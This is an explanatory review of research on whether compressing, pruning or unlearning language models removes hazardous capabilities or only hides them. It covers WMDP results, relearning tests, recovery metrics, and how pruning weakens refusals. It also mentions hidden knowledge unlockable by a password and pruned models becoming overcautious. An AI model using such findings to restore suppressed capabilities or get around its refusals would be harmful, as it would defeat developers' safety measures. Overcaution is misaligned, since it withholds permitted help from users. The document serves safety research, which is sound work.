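# Does compressing or pruning a neural network remove dangerous capabilities or only hide them?

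## What removing a capability would mean, and how it is tested

Large language models learn from text, some of which covers dangerous subjects such as modifying viruses or breaking into computer systems. A developer may want to remove such knowledge from a finished model, and researchers have proposed several methods for doing so. Developers also shrink finished models, usually to save memory and money, which changes or deletes many of the numbers that make up the model. In both cases, someone has to determine whether the model has lost a dangerous capability or has only stopped showing it in tests. *Capability* here means what a model can do on a kind of task, including what it could do after a modest amount of further training.

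Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, gave the language model Zephyr-7B 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology relevant to weapons, and it answered 63.7% correctly. They then trained it further with a method meant to erase that knowledge. Its score fell to 31.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while its score on a broad exam of general knowledge fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. The model could have produced these scores either because it had lost the hazardous knowledge or because it still had the knowledge but was blocked from using it in its answers. Li and colleagues acknowledged the second possibility, noting that their method altered only three layers of the network and so "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

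### The techniques

A neural network turns an input into an output using a large set of numbers called *weights*, of which Zephyr-7B has about seven billion. The weights sit in layers, and each layer passes its results, the *activations*, to the next. Within a layer, a *neuron* combines many inputs into one number, and an *attention head* carries information from one position in the text to another. Training adjusts the weights in small steps that each make the model slightly better at predicting the next piece of text. *Pretraining* is the long first run over a huge, mixed collection of text. *Fine-tuning* is a later, much shorter run of the same process on less text. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and declines harmful requests. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune a model, which matters most for *open-weight* models, whose weights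 anyone can download and change.

*Pruning* removes parts of a network. It can set individual weights to zero, usually those ranked lowest by some measure of importance, or it can delete whole neurons, attention heads or layers. Developers mostly prune to save memory and computation, so they remove the parts that contribute least to general performance. They can also use the same methods to target the parts that matter most to one unwanted capability.

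*Quantization* keeps every weight but stores it with fewer bits. Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 values and four bits only 16, so each weight is rounded to the nearest available value, and two slightly different weights can become identical. Besides saving memory, quantization can therefore help test whether unlearning removed knowledge or only hid it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used it this way in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, rounding the weights of models that had undergone unlearning.

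*Unlearning* is further training, or direct editing of the weights, meant to make a model lose chosen knowledge and keep the rest. It works from two bodies of text, a *forget set* that stands for what should go and a *retain set* that stands for what should stay. Most methods look for weights that minimize a sum of the form

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

where L_forget is large while the model still handles the forget set well, L_retain is large when the model has got worse on the retain set, and α fixes how much the developer cares about avoiding damage. RMU, the method Li and colleagues applied to Zephyr-7B, builds L_forget from the model's activations, which it scrambles on hazardous text.

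*Distillation* trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. For each stretch of text, the student learns to give the possible next words the same probabilities as the teacher. The student is often smaller, and it may start from random weights rather than the teacher's, in which case it learns only from the teacher's outputs.

### Removal and hiding

The everyday idea of deletion comes from databases, where an operator can find a record and erase it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that nobody can cleanly find and delete a particular piece of information in a trained model's weights. The paper therefore distinguishes between removing training data's influence on the weights and suppressing content in the outputs, two aims that the unlearning literature often conflates.

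Requiring that no trace of a capability remain in the weights is too strict a definition of removal. A model trained on plenty of ordinary biology but no virology already holds much of what it needs to learn virology, and will learn it given enough data and training. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, accept that relearning through further training is unavoidable, but treat disproportionately fast relearning as evidence of leftover knowledge.

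Researchers usually judge removal against a *reference model*, which has the same design and training as the original except that its developers left out the forget set. *Removal* is a change after which regaining the capability takes about as much training as teaching it to the reference model. *Hiding* is a change that stops the capability from showing in tests while the weights still hold most of what it needs, so that it comes back with far less training. The amount of training can be measured in examples, steps or hours of computing. For example, if a reference model needs 2,000 steps of fine-tuning to reach 60% on some test, a treated model that needs 1,900 steps has lost the capability for practical purposes. If the treated model needs only 40, the capability was hidden. Many real cases will fall between these two, so removal is a matter of degree.

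A *relearning test* fine-tunes a treated model and measures how fast the lost capability returns. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes one way to score this test, the Anamnesis Index, which divides the treated model's relearning time by that of a retrained model. Relearning time is how long a model takes to come within a set margin of the original accuracy. A value near 1 indicates effective unlearning, and a value well below 1 indicates leftover information; the two invented models above would get 0.95 and 0.02. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) uses the same idea as a training goal. Its measure combines how badly the model currently does on the forget set with how hard it would be to train that performance back.

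The results of a relearning test depend on the fine-tuning data. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in most tests researchers fine-tune on a small part of the forget set or on related text, and that models quickly regain a significant part of what they had lost. With enough of this text, however, a model could learn the content from scratch, so Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, cap the relearning data at the size of the forget set. Fine-tuning on harmless text is a clearer test, because a reference model that never learned the content should not acquire it this way. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that unlearned models tend to recover the forgotten content when fine-tuned on such text.

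A low test score is too weak a standard for removal, even if "no trace" is too strict. Matching the outputs of a model that never learned the capability is also too weak. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small model of 100 million weights on English and Korean text, and a reference model of the same design on the English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs matched the reference model's almost exactly on both languages. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500 steps, the originally bilingual model learned it much faster at every learning rate they tried. A third model, which had started from random weights and been trained to give the same outputs, learned Korean at about the same pace as the reference model. The difference therefore lay in the weights that the bilingual model kept from its first training,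 and a test of its behavior before the Korean fine-tuning would have missed it.

The most obvious problem with the reference model is that training a second large model from scratch to check the first is rarely affordable, so experiments with a true reference model mostly use small ones. Researchers can get around this by fine-tuning a model on new facts and then trying to remove them, using the model from before fine-tuning as the reference. However, *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, found that unlearning erases facts planted this way faster than knowledge from pretraining. A method that works on planted facts may therefore do worse on the hazardous knowledge that developers worry about.

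Two theoretical results limit how closely unlearning can match retraining without the forgotten data. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) analyzes a simple linear model that two developers train on the same data in different orders. Unlearning steps on the forget set drive the two versions apart exponentially fast, so they cannot both reach the same reference model. In *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) study methods that use only the trained model and the forget set. They prove that different datasets can produce the same trained model but very different retrained models once the same examples are removed, so such a method cannot always determine which model to aim for. The definition based on relearning time is weaker, since it requires only that relearning take about as long as it would for the retrained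 model.

A more practical worry is that the reference model may have the capability anyway. Bogen and colleagues observe that a generator trained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman might still draw something like him, because models generalize from the remaining data. The treated model could then fully meet the standard and still be dangerous.

Still, it is hard to do without the comparison to a retrained model. *UNO* (2025), a study of image generators, gave unlearned models and a retrained model the same 50 relearning updates. On handwritten digits, every unlearned model regained less of the forgotten class than the retrained model did, but on celebrity faces, they all regained more. A fixed rule, such as "the capability must not return within 50 steps", would have misjudged at least one of these cases.

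### The WMDP benchmark

Most of the experiments on hazardous knowledge use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which Li and colleagues built from 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one. The grader counts the letter from A to D that the model rates most probable as its answer, so the test records an answer even when the model would refuse the question in conversation.

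WMDP deliberately tests for dangerous knowledge indirectly, since a public exam on how to build a weapon would itself be a hazard. Its questions cover precursors to, neighbors of and components of that knowledge, and the team removed any that experts flagged as sensitive. They kept 122 of the removed biology questions as a private check. Zephyr-7B scored about the same on the private and public questions before RMU, and again after it. This is decent evidence that the public questions track the more sensitive material, though only for one model and one unlearning method.

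Li and colleagues say that a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into the steps that a weapon requires. The questions also leave out laboratory images, tool use and long projects. A bigger problem for experiments on removal is that a model can answer many of the questions correctly without the knowledge they are meant to test. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always picking the longest option scores 46% on the biology part. Three other language models could guess the answers to 405 of the biology questions, nearly a third, from the options alone. O'Brien and colleagues discarded those and kept 868. They also made a version that hides the list of options and measures how probable the model finds each answer separately, so the model cannot compare them.

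The cybersecurity part has the same weakness. One question is about the purpose of a setting called "max_len", and the correct answer is that it sets a maximum length. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examined 28 questions from this part. The correct answer was the longest option in 52% of the 21 questions on which an unlearned model's accuracy rose again after an attack, compared with 14% of the other seven. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the finding on biology. When a treated model's WMDP score rises after fine-tuning, part of the increase may come from recovered skill at taking multiple-choice tests.

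### Two formulas

Raw percentages mislead because a model that knows nothing still scores 25%. *Chance-corrected retention* takes that floor away:

retention = (score after − chance) / (score before − chance)

If a hypothetical model falls from 65% to 35% on a four-option test, where guessing would score about 25%, it keeps (35 − 25) / (65 − 25) = 0.25 of its above-chance score. Dividing 35 by 65 would wrongly suggest that more than half of its knowledge is left. The same calculation for Zephyr-7B's biology score gives 6.2 / 38.7, or about 0.16. The remaining 6.2 points are too many to attribute to luck, because the standard deviation of a guesser's score on 1,273 questions is only about 1.2 points.

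Retention of the targeted capability has to be compared with retention of general ability, because a broken model scores at chance on everything. If the hypothetical model also drops from 60% to 53% on a general exam, its retention there is 28 / 35 = 0.80, so the treatment has reduced the targeted capability much more than general ability. Xu and colleagues call forgetting *catastrophic* when performance on the retain set collapses along with performance on the forget set, and *reversible* when relearning nearly restores the original performance on the forget set. The ideal is forgetting that is neither catastrophic nor reversible, which they found exceptionally hard to achieve.

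For relearning tests the better zero point is the reference model, which guesses from answer length as well as any other model and so takes that knack out of the calculation. The *recovery fraction* is the share of the gap between the reference model and the original that the treated model regains:

recovery fraction = (score after recovery − reference score) / (original score − reference score)

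Suppose the original model scores 65%, the reference model 33%, and the treated model 30% at first and 61% after fine-tuning. The recovery fraction is (61 − 33) / (65 − 33) = 0.875. This suggests the capability was hidden, but the model may also have learned something new from the fine-tuning text. Fine-tuning the reference model in the same way estimates how much new learning contributes. If its score rises to 41%, its recovery fraction is (41 − 33) / (65 − 33) = 0.25, which leaves 0.875 − 0.25 = 0.625 that new learning does not explain.

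Published figures do not all use this formula. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, divide the treated model's accuracy after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. This ratio is convenient because it needs no reference model, but a model that only guesses does not score zero. If the original reaches 66%, guessing gives 25 / 66 = 0.38. Other researchers report the gain in percentage points, and *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) objects that gains from different starting scores are hard to compare. For example, a model that climbs from 26% to 50% gains more than one that climbs from 40% to 55%, but its final score is still lower. The paper compares versions of the models that had nearly the same score before relearning.

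### Knowledge, skill and refusal

A test score depends on a model's knowledge, its skill and its tendency to refuse, and a treatment such as pruning may change each of these separately. *Knowledge* means the facts held in the model's weights. *Skill* is the ability to use facts, which includes reading a passage and reasoning from it. *Refusal* is a habit that fine-tuning has added to most released models, and it keeps them from using their knowledge or skill on requests they have been trained to treat as harmful.

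A model trained to refuse can score as low on a multiple-choice exam as one trained to forget, so a low score alone doesn't show that knowledge has been erased. Łucki and colleagues compared a version of Zephyr-7B treated with RMU, a method meant to erase hazardous knowledge, with a copy they had fine-tuned to refuse questions on the same topics. On the biology questions, the original model scored 64.4%, the RMU version 29.9% and the refusing copy 27.9%.

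A model can also lack knowledge of a subject but have the skill to use it when it is supplied. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. Models that had never trained on the hazardous text did well when given the abstract, so they could use facts they had not learned. Models treated with circuit breaking, a fine-tuning method that disrupts activations on harmful text, resisted answering even when the abstract contained the answer. The worst outcome for a compressed model is to keep the facts and the skill but lose the refusals. Such a model could be more dangerous than the original even though its average score on general exams has dropped.

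Fine-tuning helps distinguish a model that withholds facts from one that lacks them. Roger (2024) writes in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* that fine-tuning should make the model "try" to answer, and if the model still fails on facts that the fine-tuning did not cover, it probably lacks them. This inference depends on fine-tuning breaking through whatever hides the facts, which Roger expects it to do for anyone with full access to the weights and decent resources. If a developer ever found a lock that fine-tuning could not break, a model that still contained the hazardous facts would pass every relearning test, yet might produce them for someone with the right password.

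## What small models lose when pruned and regain when retrained

After pruning a model to save memory, developers usually fine-tune it briefly to repair the damage, a step called *healing*. Experiments on healing are evidence on whether pruning removes capabilities or only hides them, because they record what a model can no longer do after pruning and how much training brings it back. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed whole layers from four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights each, healed them, and measured six capabilities at each stage.

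### How the layers are chosen

Removing whole layers, or *depth pruning*, is possible because each layer of a language model adds its result to its input and passes on the sum. With one layer missing, the next still receives something close to its usual input. Dhoka and colleagues ranked the layers by *Block Influence*. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, introduced this score, which measures how much a layer changes the activations passing through it:

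BI_i = 1 − average of (x_i · x_{i+1}) / (‖x_i‖ ‖x_{i+1}‖)

Here x_i is the list of activations entering layer i at one position in the text, and x_{i+1} is the list leaving it. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between them. A layer that turns its input by 10 degrees scores about 0.015, and one that turns it by 60 degrees scores 0.5. The developer runs sample text through the model, averages the scores over all positions, and deletes the layers with the lowest averages.

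A layer with a low score does little on average but may still be essential for some tasks. When Men and colleagues used the method to cut 27% of the weights from Llama 2 7B, the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, fell only from 45.4 to 44.0. But its score for summarizing articles fell from 19.4 to 0.7.

Dhoka and colleagues removed two of the 16 layers in both Llama-3.2-1B and OLMo-2-1B, four of 24 in SmolLM2-1.7B and seven of 28 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. They chose these amounts to keep the damage measurable, since Llama fell to the lowest measurable level on five of the six capabilities when it lost four layers. Because the amounts differ, the results show which capabilities break first within a model, but not which model withstands pruning best.

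### What the cuts broke

Two of the six capabilities, *structured output* and *function calling*, matter mostly for models that operate other software. Structured output is writing data in a machine-readable format, and function calling is naming the right software function and supplying its arguments. The other four were following checkable instructions, solving arithmetic word problems from the GSM8K dataset, refusing unsafe prompts while answering harmless ones, and answering 300 MMLU questions.

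After pruning, every model kept only 0–5% of its original score on function calling and 0–7% on mathematics. The models kept 4–49% on structured output and 20–66% on instruction following. Much of the function-calling failure came from badly formatted answers. Only 6% of the pruned Llama's answers and none of the pruned Qwen's contained a call that software could read, so both models would have scored close to zero even if they could still tell which function to call.

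Knowledge seemed to hold up much better, partly because guessing inflated the retention figures. The published figures imply that the original Llama answered about 97 of the 300 questions correctly and the pruned one about 74, while guessing gives 75 on average. Retention is 74 / 97 = 0.76 before subtracting the expected correct guesses and (74 − 75) / (97 − 75) = −0.05 afterwards, so the pruned model showed no knowledge on this test. The original had shown little either, which makes the Llama result fragile. SmolLM2, which started from a higher score, kept 0.68 after the same correction.

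The safety score also has a floor, because it averages the share of unsafe prompts refused and the share of harmless prompts answered. A model that refuses everything or nothing therefore scores 0.5. Correcting for this lowers safety retention from 0.75–0.85 to 0.29–0.64. After these corrections, function calling and mathematics are still among the most damaged abilities in every model, but the order of the rest varies by model.

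### What came back

For healing, Dhoka and colleagues collected examples of every capability except knowledge, plus a set of general instructions. The unpruned model wrote the answers, and they kept only those that showed the skill, such as correct solutions to mathematics problems. They trained with low-rank adapters, small added matrices that adjust each layer while its own weights stay fixed. One set of runs used 1 million tokens (words and word fragments), split evenly among the six kinds of example, and another used 4.48 million.

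The table shows the share of its original score that each model had after pruning, after retraining on 1 million tokens, and after retraining on 4.48 million tokens. These shares are not corrected for chance.

| Capability | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | SmolLM2-1.7B | OLMo-2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured output | 0.06 → 1.49 → 1.33 | 0.04 → 0.73 → 0.75 | 0.21 → 0.90 → 0.95 | 0.49 → 0.77 → 0.86 |
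| Function calling | 0.00 → 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.00 → 0.54 → 0.62 | 0.05 → 0.93 → 0.77 | 0.04 → 0.97 → 0.98 |
| Instruction following | 0.43 → 0.67 → 0.70 | 0.20 → 0.58 → 0.59 | 0.33 → 0.70 → 0.77 | 0.66 → 0.71 → 0.73 |
| Mathematics | 0.07 → 0.38 → 0.58 | 0.00 → 0.21 → 0.29 | 0.06 → 0.15 → 0.34 | 0.02 → 0.21 → 0.37 |
| Safety | 0.75 → 1.04 → 1.02 | 0.80 → 0.96 → 1.00 | 0.77 → 1.04 → 0.97 | 0.85 → 0.96 → 0.98 |
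| Knowledge | 0.76 → 1.15 → 1.15 | 0.57 → 0.67 → 0.67 | 0.87 → 0.96 → 0.94 | 0.72 → 0.81 → 0.80 |

Pruning reduced function calling and mathematics equally, but function calling had mostly recovered in three of the four models after 1 million tokens of retraining. Mathematics was still below 0.6 in all four after 4.48 million. The score right after pruning is therefore a poor predictor of how hard a capability will be to restore.

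### Surviving skill or new learning

One million tokens is about a millionth of a trillion-token pretraining run, and a network starting from random weights would learn almost nothing from it. The remaining layers must have kept most of what function calling requires, but they may have kept general skill with language and code rather than function calling itself. A model that had never seen a function call might also learn the format from the roughly 170,000 tokens of examples in the mixture. Dhoka and colleagues had no such model for comparison, so their results cannot be used to calculate a recovery fraction as defined earlier.

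The healing data also closely matched the tests. The mathematics examples came from the GSM8K training set, and the test problems also came from GSM8K. On structured output, the healed Llama scored about 1.5 times as high as the original, so healing must have taught it something it had not known before pruning. Some of the gains on other capabilities may also be new learning.

A repair that involves no training gives clearer evidence that a skill survived pruning. Chen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple Linear Patch Revives Layer-Pruned Large Language Models*, observed that removing layers leaves activations at the wrong size for the next remaining layer. Their patch rotates the activations to spread out extreme values, then multiplies each channel by the ratio of its average size after the deleted layers to its average size before them. With five layers removed, a patched Llama-3-8B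 kept 94.15% of its question-answering score, compared with 90.84% for the best earlier method. When Dhoka and colleagues tried the patch on their small models, it restored some of the models' ability to call functions and produce structured output, though on average it recovered less than healing did. Rescaling cannot teach a model to call functions, so the part of that skill that returned was still in the weights, blocked by the mismatch in activation size.

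The retraining data had no examples specifically for knowledge, so the recovery of knowledge is also harder to attribute to new learning. Qwen's knowledge score, corrected for chance, rose from 0.24 of the original model's score to about 0.42 after retraining on 1 million tokens, and was no higher after 4.48 million. Training on general instructions apparently restored access to some facts, but the rest were either lost with the deleted layers or needed different training to recover.

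Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, compared the general ability of a pruned model with that of a model trained from scratch. They trained a large model on 200 billion tokens, removed half its layers, and retrained it on 50 billion more. They then trained a model of the same reduced shape from random weights on the same 50 billion. The pruned model averaged 64.4% over eight tests and the new one 60.7%, so the inherited weights still helped after 50 billion tokens of retraining. The advantage shrank as more layers were removed and had nearly vanished when only two of 32 remained. By the relearning standard, cutting that deeply comes close to true removal, but it removes almost everything the model could do.

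Mathematics is the best candidate for an ability that lighter pruning removes rather than hides. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed a quarter of the layers from larger models and then fine-tuned all the remaining weights on GSM8K training problems. Fine-tuning raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before pruning. Mistral-7B reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1% before pruning. Pruning also damaged performance on sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, which have single-digit answers and no long chain of steps in which a model could lose track. A publicly released model that had lost half its layers, and had been pruned and trained differently, was still poor at such sums after about 94 billion tokens of further training. Shrestha and colleagues treat that result as only suggestive and do not conclude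 that recovery is impossible.

A short retraining run can also make a slow recovery look like a permanent loss. Before some of their retraining runs, Dhoka and colleagues ran trials of up to 300,000 tokens and fitted curves to predict how far each capability would return. They predicted that mathematics would reach at most 0.10 on Qwen and 0.04 on SmolLM2, but the two models reached 0.29 and 0.34 after retraining on 4.48 million tokens. Anyone using a relearning test to certify that a capability is gone could make the same mistake.

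### Models built for mathematics and code

Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, removed neurons rather than layers from models that specialize in mathematics or code. To preserve each model's specialty, they scored each neuron by how much more active it was on that specialty than on ordinary dialogue and reading questions, then deleted the lowest-scoring neurons. Accuracy held up fairly well until they had removed 15–20% of the neurons. With 35% removed, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 57.9% for the 7-billion-weight mathematics model and from 62.8% to 6.7% for the 1.5-billion-weight code model.

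Some of this damage was again separate from mathematical skill. With 30% of its neurons removed, the larger mathematics model repeated itself endlessly on 99.7% of problems, yet it got 68.7% of them right because it usually gave the answer before it started to loop. Fine-tuning cut the looping to 22.8% of problems and raised accuracy to 80.6%.

Siam and colleagues did test for recovery. At the heaviest pruning level, fine-tuning restored between 43% and 59% of the accuracy that each of the four models had lost. As in the study of small models, the mathematics training problems came from the same collection as the test, and there was no comparison model that lacked the skill. The researchers also deleted the neurons most specific to the specialty, and removing about 10% of them reduced accuracy to zero. They do not report fine-tuning those models, which would have been the more informative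 test of whether pruning can remove a skill.

### Memorized text

Language models can reproduce some passages of their training data word for word, which may expose private or copyrighted text. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, reduced this copying by switching off attention heads. They attached an on-off switch to each head, froze all the weights, and trained the switches to turn off as many heads as possible without making the model worse at predicting ordinary text. In GPT-2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion weights, this turned off 729 of 1,200 heads. When given the first 32 tokens of each passage, the original model continued 5,540 passages exactly, and the pruned model continued 473. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell slightly, from 10.08 to 9.16.

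Turning off the same number of heads at random left even fewer passages, 330, but only because it broke the model, raising its perplexity to 147.

Exact recitation is also a fragile measure of memorization. A single wrong token ends it, so a small loss of confidence at each step has a large effect. A model with a 99.9% chance of getting each token right completes a 32-token passage about 97% of the time. At 95% per token, it does so only about 19% of the time. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro found such a loss of confidence in Pythia-2.8B, a somewhat larger model. After pruning, the gap between the scores of the top two candidates for the next token fell from 8.79 to 3.60 on memorized passages, but the gap on other text was only 1.86. The pruned model was still more confident on memorized passages than on other text, which suggests that it retained a trace of them.

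Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro did not test whether the passages could be recovered. They describe the method as a safeguard applied while the model runs, not as unlearning, since the weights are unchanged and anyone who has them can turn the heads back on. They also checked only the single continuation produced by always taking the most probable token, which can miss recoverable passages. In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026), one method of editing memorized text out of a model left 12.6% of passages recoverable by that measure, but 32.0% when the researchers checked 21 outputs for each passage.

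In an earlier experiment, *Pruning as a Defense* (2025), Gupta, Waghela and colleagues deleted the smallest weights in models of up to 12 billion weights and found less memorized text, but they also did not retrain the models to see whether it returned. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) suggests that it might, because a memorized secret that had been suppressed by editing the weights came back after one to three steps of training on the secret itself. This would prove that the secret was hidden rather than removed only if a model that had never seen it needed many more steps to learn it.

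### Refusal

Pruning lowered the refusal rate on unsafe prompts in all four small models, from 66–97% to 29–51%. The drop probably overstates the rise in harmful answers. Dhoka and colleagues counted a response as a refusal only if its opening contained one of 27 phrases, so gibberish counted as compliance, and they did not judge whether the answers were harmful. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) avoids counting gibberish as compliance by sorting responses into genuine refusals, incoherent text and harmful answers.

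Refusal also weakened in other pruning experiments. In *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026), researchers pruned Llama-3.2-1B by 10%, and it stopped refusing 9% of the harmful prompts it had refused before. Pruning it by 20% raised that figure to 14%. The loss depends partly on which parts of the network the pruning removes. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat failed to refuse 35.3% of the time after a standard method pruned it by 30%, and 21.6% of the time when the method protected the parts of the network that matter for refusal.

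A pruned model is most dangerous when it loses its refusals before its knowledge. If it loses its knowledge first, it may still respond, but with less useful information. The small models showed both patterns. After correction for chance, the pruned SmolLM2 kept 68% of its knowledge and 29% of its safety score, while the pruned Llama kept none of its knowledge and 39% of its safety score.

The same unpredictability appears in larger models. Von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) compared 17 combinations of model and compression method in *UniComp* and found no relation between the performance a model kept and its safety score (a rank correlation of −0.04). When they set half the weights to zero by one common method, Qwen-2.5-7B kept 90% of its knowledge but only 77% of its safety score, while Llama-3.1-8B kept 84% of its knowledge and all of its safety score.

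Healing can restore a model's abilities more than its refusal of unsafe prompts. The original Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. Dhoka and colleagues tested a planning algorithm that chose a healing mixture with no safety examples for this model. The healed model recovered much of its function calling, but refused only 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones. Its combined safety score fell only from 0.73 to 0.72 because the gain on harmless prompts offset most of the loss on unsafe ones, so the combined score alone would not show the drop in unsafe prompts refused.

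### Pruning as a safety measure

Block Influence and similar scores measure how much a layer or weight contributes on sample text, not whether that contribution is dangerous. A different sample can change which abilities survive pruning. A pruned Llama-3.1-8B solved 55% of GSM8K problems when von Rad and colleagues used mathematics and science problems to choose which weights to prune, compared with 36.9% when they used general web text.

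Pruning tends to damage multi-step reasoning before factual recall. Llama-3.1-8B kept 84% of its knowledge score but only 40% of its reasoning score after losing half its weights. Neither Dhoka and colleagues nor Siam and colleagues tested hazardous knowledge, but if it behaves like other factual knowledge, the recall that WMDP measures would be among the last abilities to disappear. The losses in reasoning and tool use could make a freshly pruned model less able to carry out a dangerous project. However, a developer would normally retrain the model before releasing it, because customers need these abilities too, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it further.

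## Pruning aimed at a single capability

To delete one capability, a developer has to prune the parts of the network that the capability depends on most, rather than the parts that contribute least overall. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, proposed a simple way to do this for neurons, called *selective pruning*. They tested it mainly on coding, which has good datasets and carries little risk to study, as a stand-in for skills that a developer might want to delete, such as manipulation.

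### How selective pruning works

The method needs a forget set, here computer code, and a retain set, here general text with most of the code filtered out. Pochinkov and Schoots ran the model on samples of both and recorded each neuron's activations. Most neurons stay near zero most of the time, so they treated a departure from zero as a sign that the neuron was passing on information. The importance of neuron n for a dataset D is the average size of its activation z, ignoring the sign:

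I(D, n) = average of |z| over D

The neuron's score compares its importance for the two sets:

score(n) = I(forget, n) / (I(retain, n) + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Suppose one neuron averages 0.6 on code and 0.1 on general text, while another averages 0.9 on both. The first scores about 6 and the second about 1, so the method deletes the first sooner, even though the second is more active on code.

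Deleting a neuron means setting the weights that lead into and out of it to zero. Pochinkov and Schoots deleted the 2% of neurons with the highest scores, ran the texts through the pruned model, recalculated all the scores and repeated this up to 50 times. They recalculated because other parts of a network sometimes take over the function of a deleted part. In practice, a developer would stop once general performance had fallen too far.

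### How far coding separated from other text

The experiments covered four families of language model, with up to 6.9 billion weights, and measured how often each model predicted the next token correctly. In OPT-6.7B, the largest model of its family in the study, pruning that reduced accuracy on code by about 35% also reduced accuracy on general text by 5%. When pruning reduced accuracy on code by about 80%, accuracy on general text fell by 20%.

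The table shows the largest gap, in percentage points, between the loss on code and the loss on general text during pruning. Feed-forward neurons are in the part of each layer that processes each position in the text separately, and attention neurons are inside the attention heads.

| Model | Feed-forward neurons | Attention neurons |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 |
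| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 |

Pythia is the only one of the four models trained without *dropout*, which switches off random neurons during training. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected dropout to spread each skill over more neurons and make it harder to delete, but the results suggest that dropout makes neurons more specialized. How well a capability can be separated from others therefore seems to depend partly on how the model was trained.

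How hard a capability is to remove also depends on what it is being separated from. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text. Hazardous biology may be similarly hard to separate from ordinary biology, since the two share so much.

Selective pruning can also suddenly damage the whole model. When Pochinkov and Schoots used it to make Llama 2 7B write fewer toxic comments, deleting 0.5% of the neurons lowered the model's MMLU score only from 33.6 to 33.0. Deleting another 0.5% lowered it to zero, apparently because the method had removed a few neurons that the rest of the model relied on.

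Next-token accuracy is a rough measure of coding ability, since many tokens in a program are spaces, brackets and line breaks. Pochinkov and Schoots ask whether pruning removed knowledge of programming or only the ability to handle text formatted as code. They thought that testing recovery by fine-tuning would be a good way to measure how "fundamentally" the method removes a behavior, but they did not do it because of the cost. Without that test, they hypothesized that pruning is more likely to remove a behavior than to hide it.

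### Whether a capability sits in particular neurons

Pruning neurons removes a capability, as that hypothesis assumes, only if the capability depended on particular neurons, the pruning score identified them, and the rest of the network can't easily compensate for their loss.

Some capabilities depend heavily on a small part of the network. Siam and colleagues reduced models' accuracy on mathematics or code to zero by deleting the neurons most specific to that subject, about 10% of the total. The models' answers to reading questions and everyday dialogue changed much less. However, the pruned models often wrote nonsense when given a problem in the targeted subject, so they may have lost the ability to write a coherent answer before they lost the ability to solve the problem.

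Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, pruned individual weights instead of neurons. In models trained to refuse harmful requests, setting about 0.0005–0.001% of the weights to zero (40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion) sharply reduced harmful answers. Most other abilities declined little, although the models became overcautious. The pruned models could still recognize a harmful request and explain why it was dangerous, so the deleted weights mattered for writing harmful answers but not for understanding harm. When the researchers tried to delete factual knowledge in the same way, they could not separate it from the model's other abilities, which suggests that pruning may be poorly suited to removing the facts that WMDP tests.

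Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, looked for the parts of Llama-3.2-1B that mattered for Python so they could keep those and delete the rest. They removed the half of the neurons and the fifth of the channels carrying activations between layers that had the smallest estimated effect on Python text, then retrained the model on Python. After 5,365 steps, it predicted Python as well as the original. A second model, with the same number of parts deleted at random, did almost exactly as well after the same retraining. If Python had depended on a distinct set of neurons, random deletion should have done more lasting harm.

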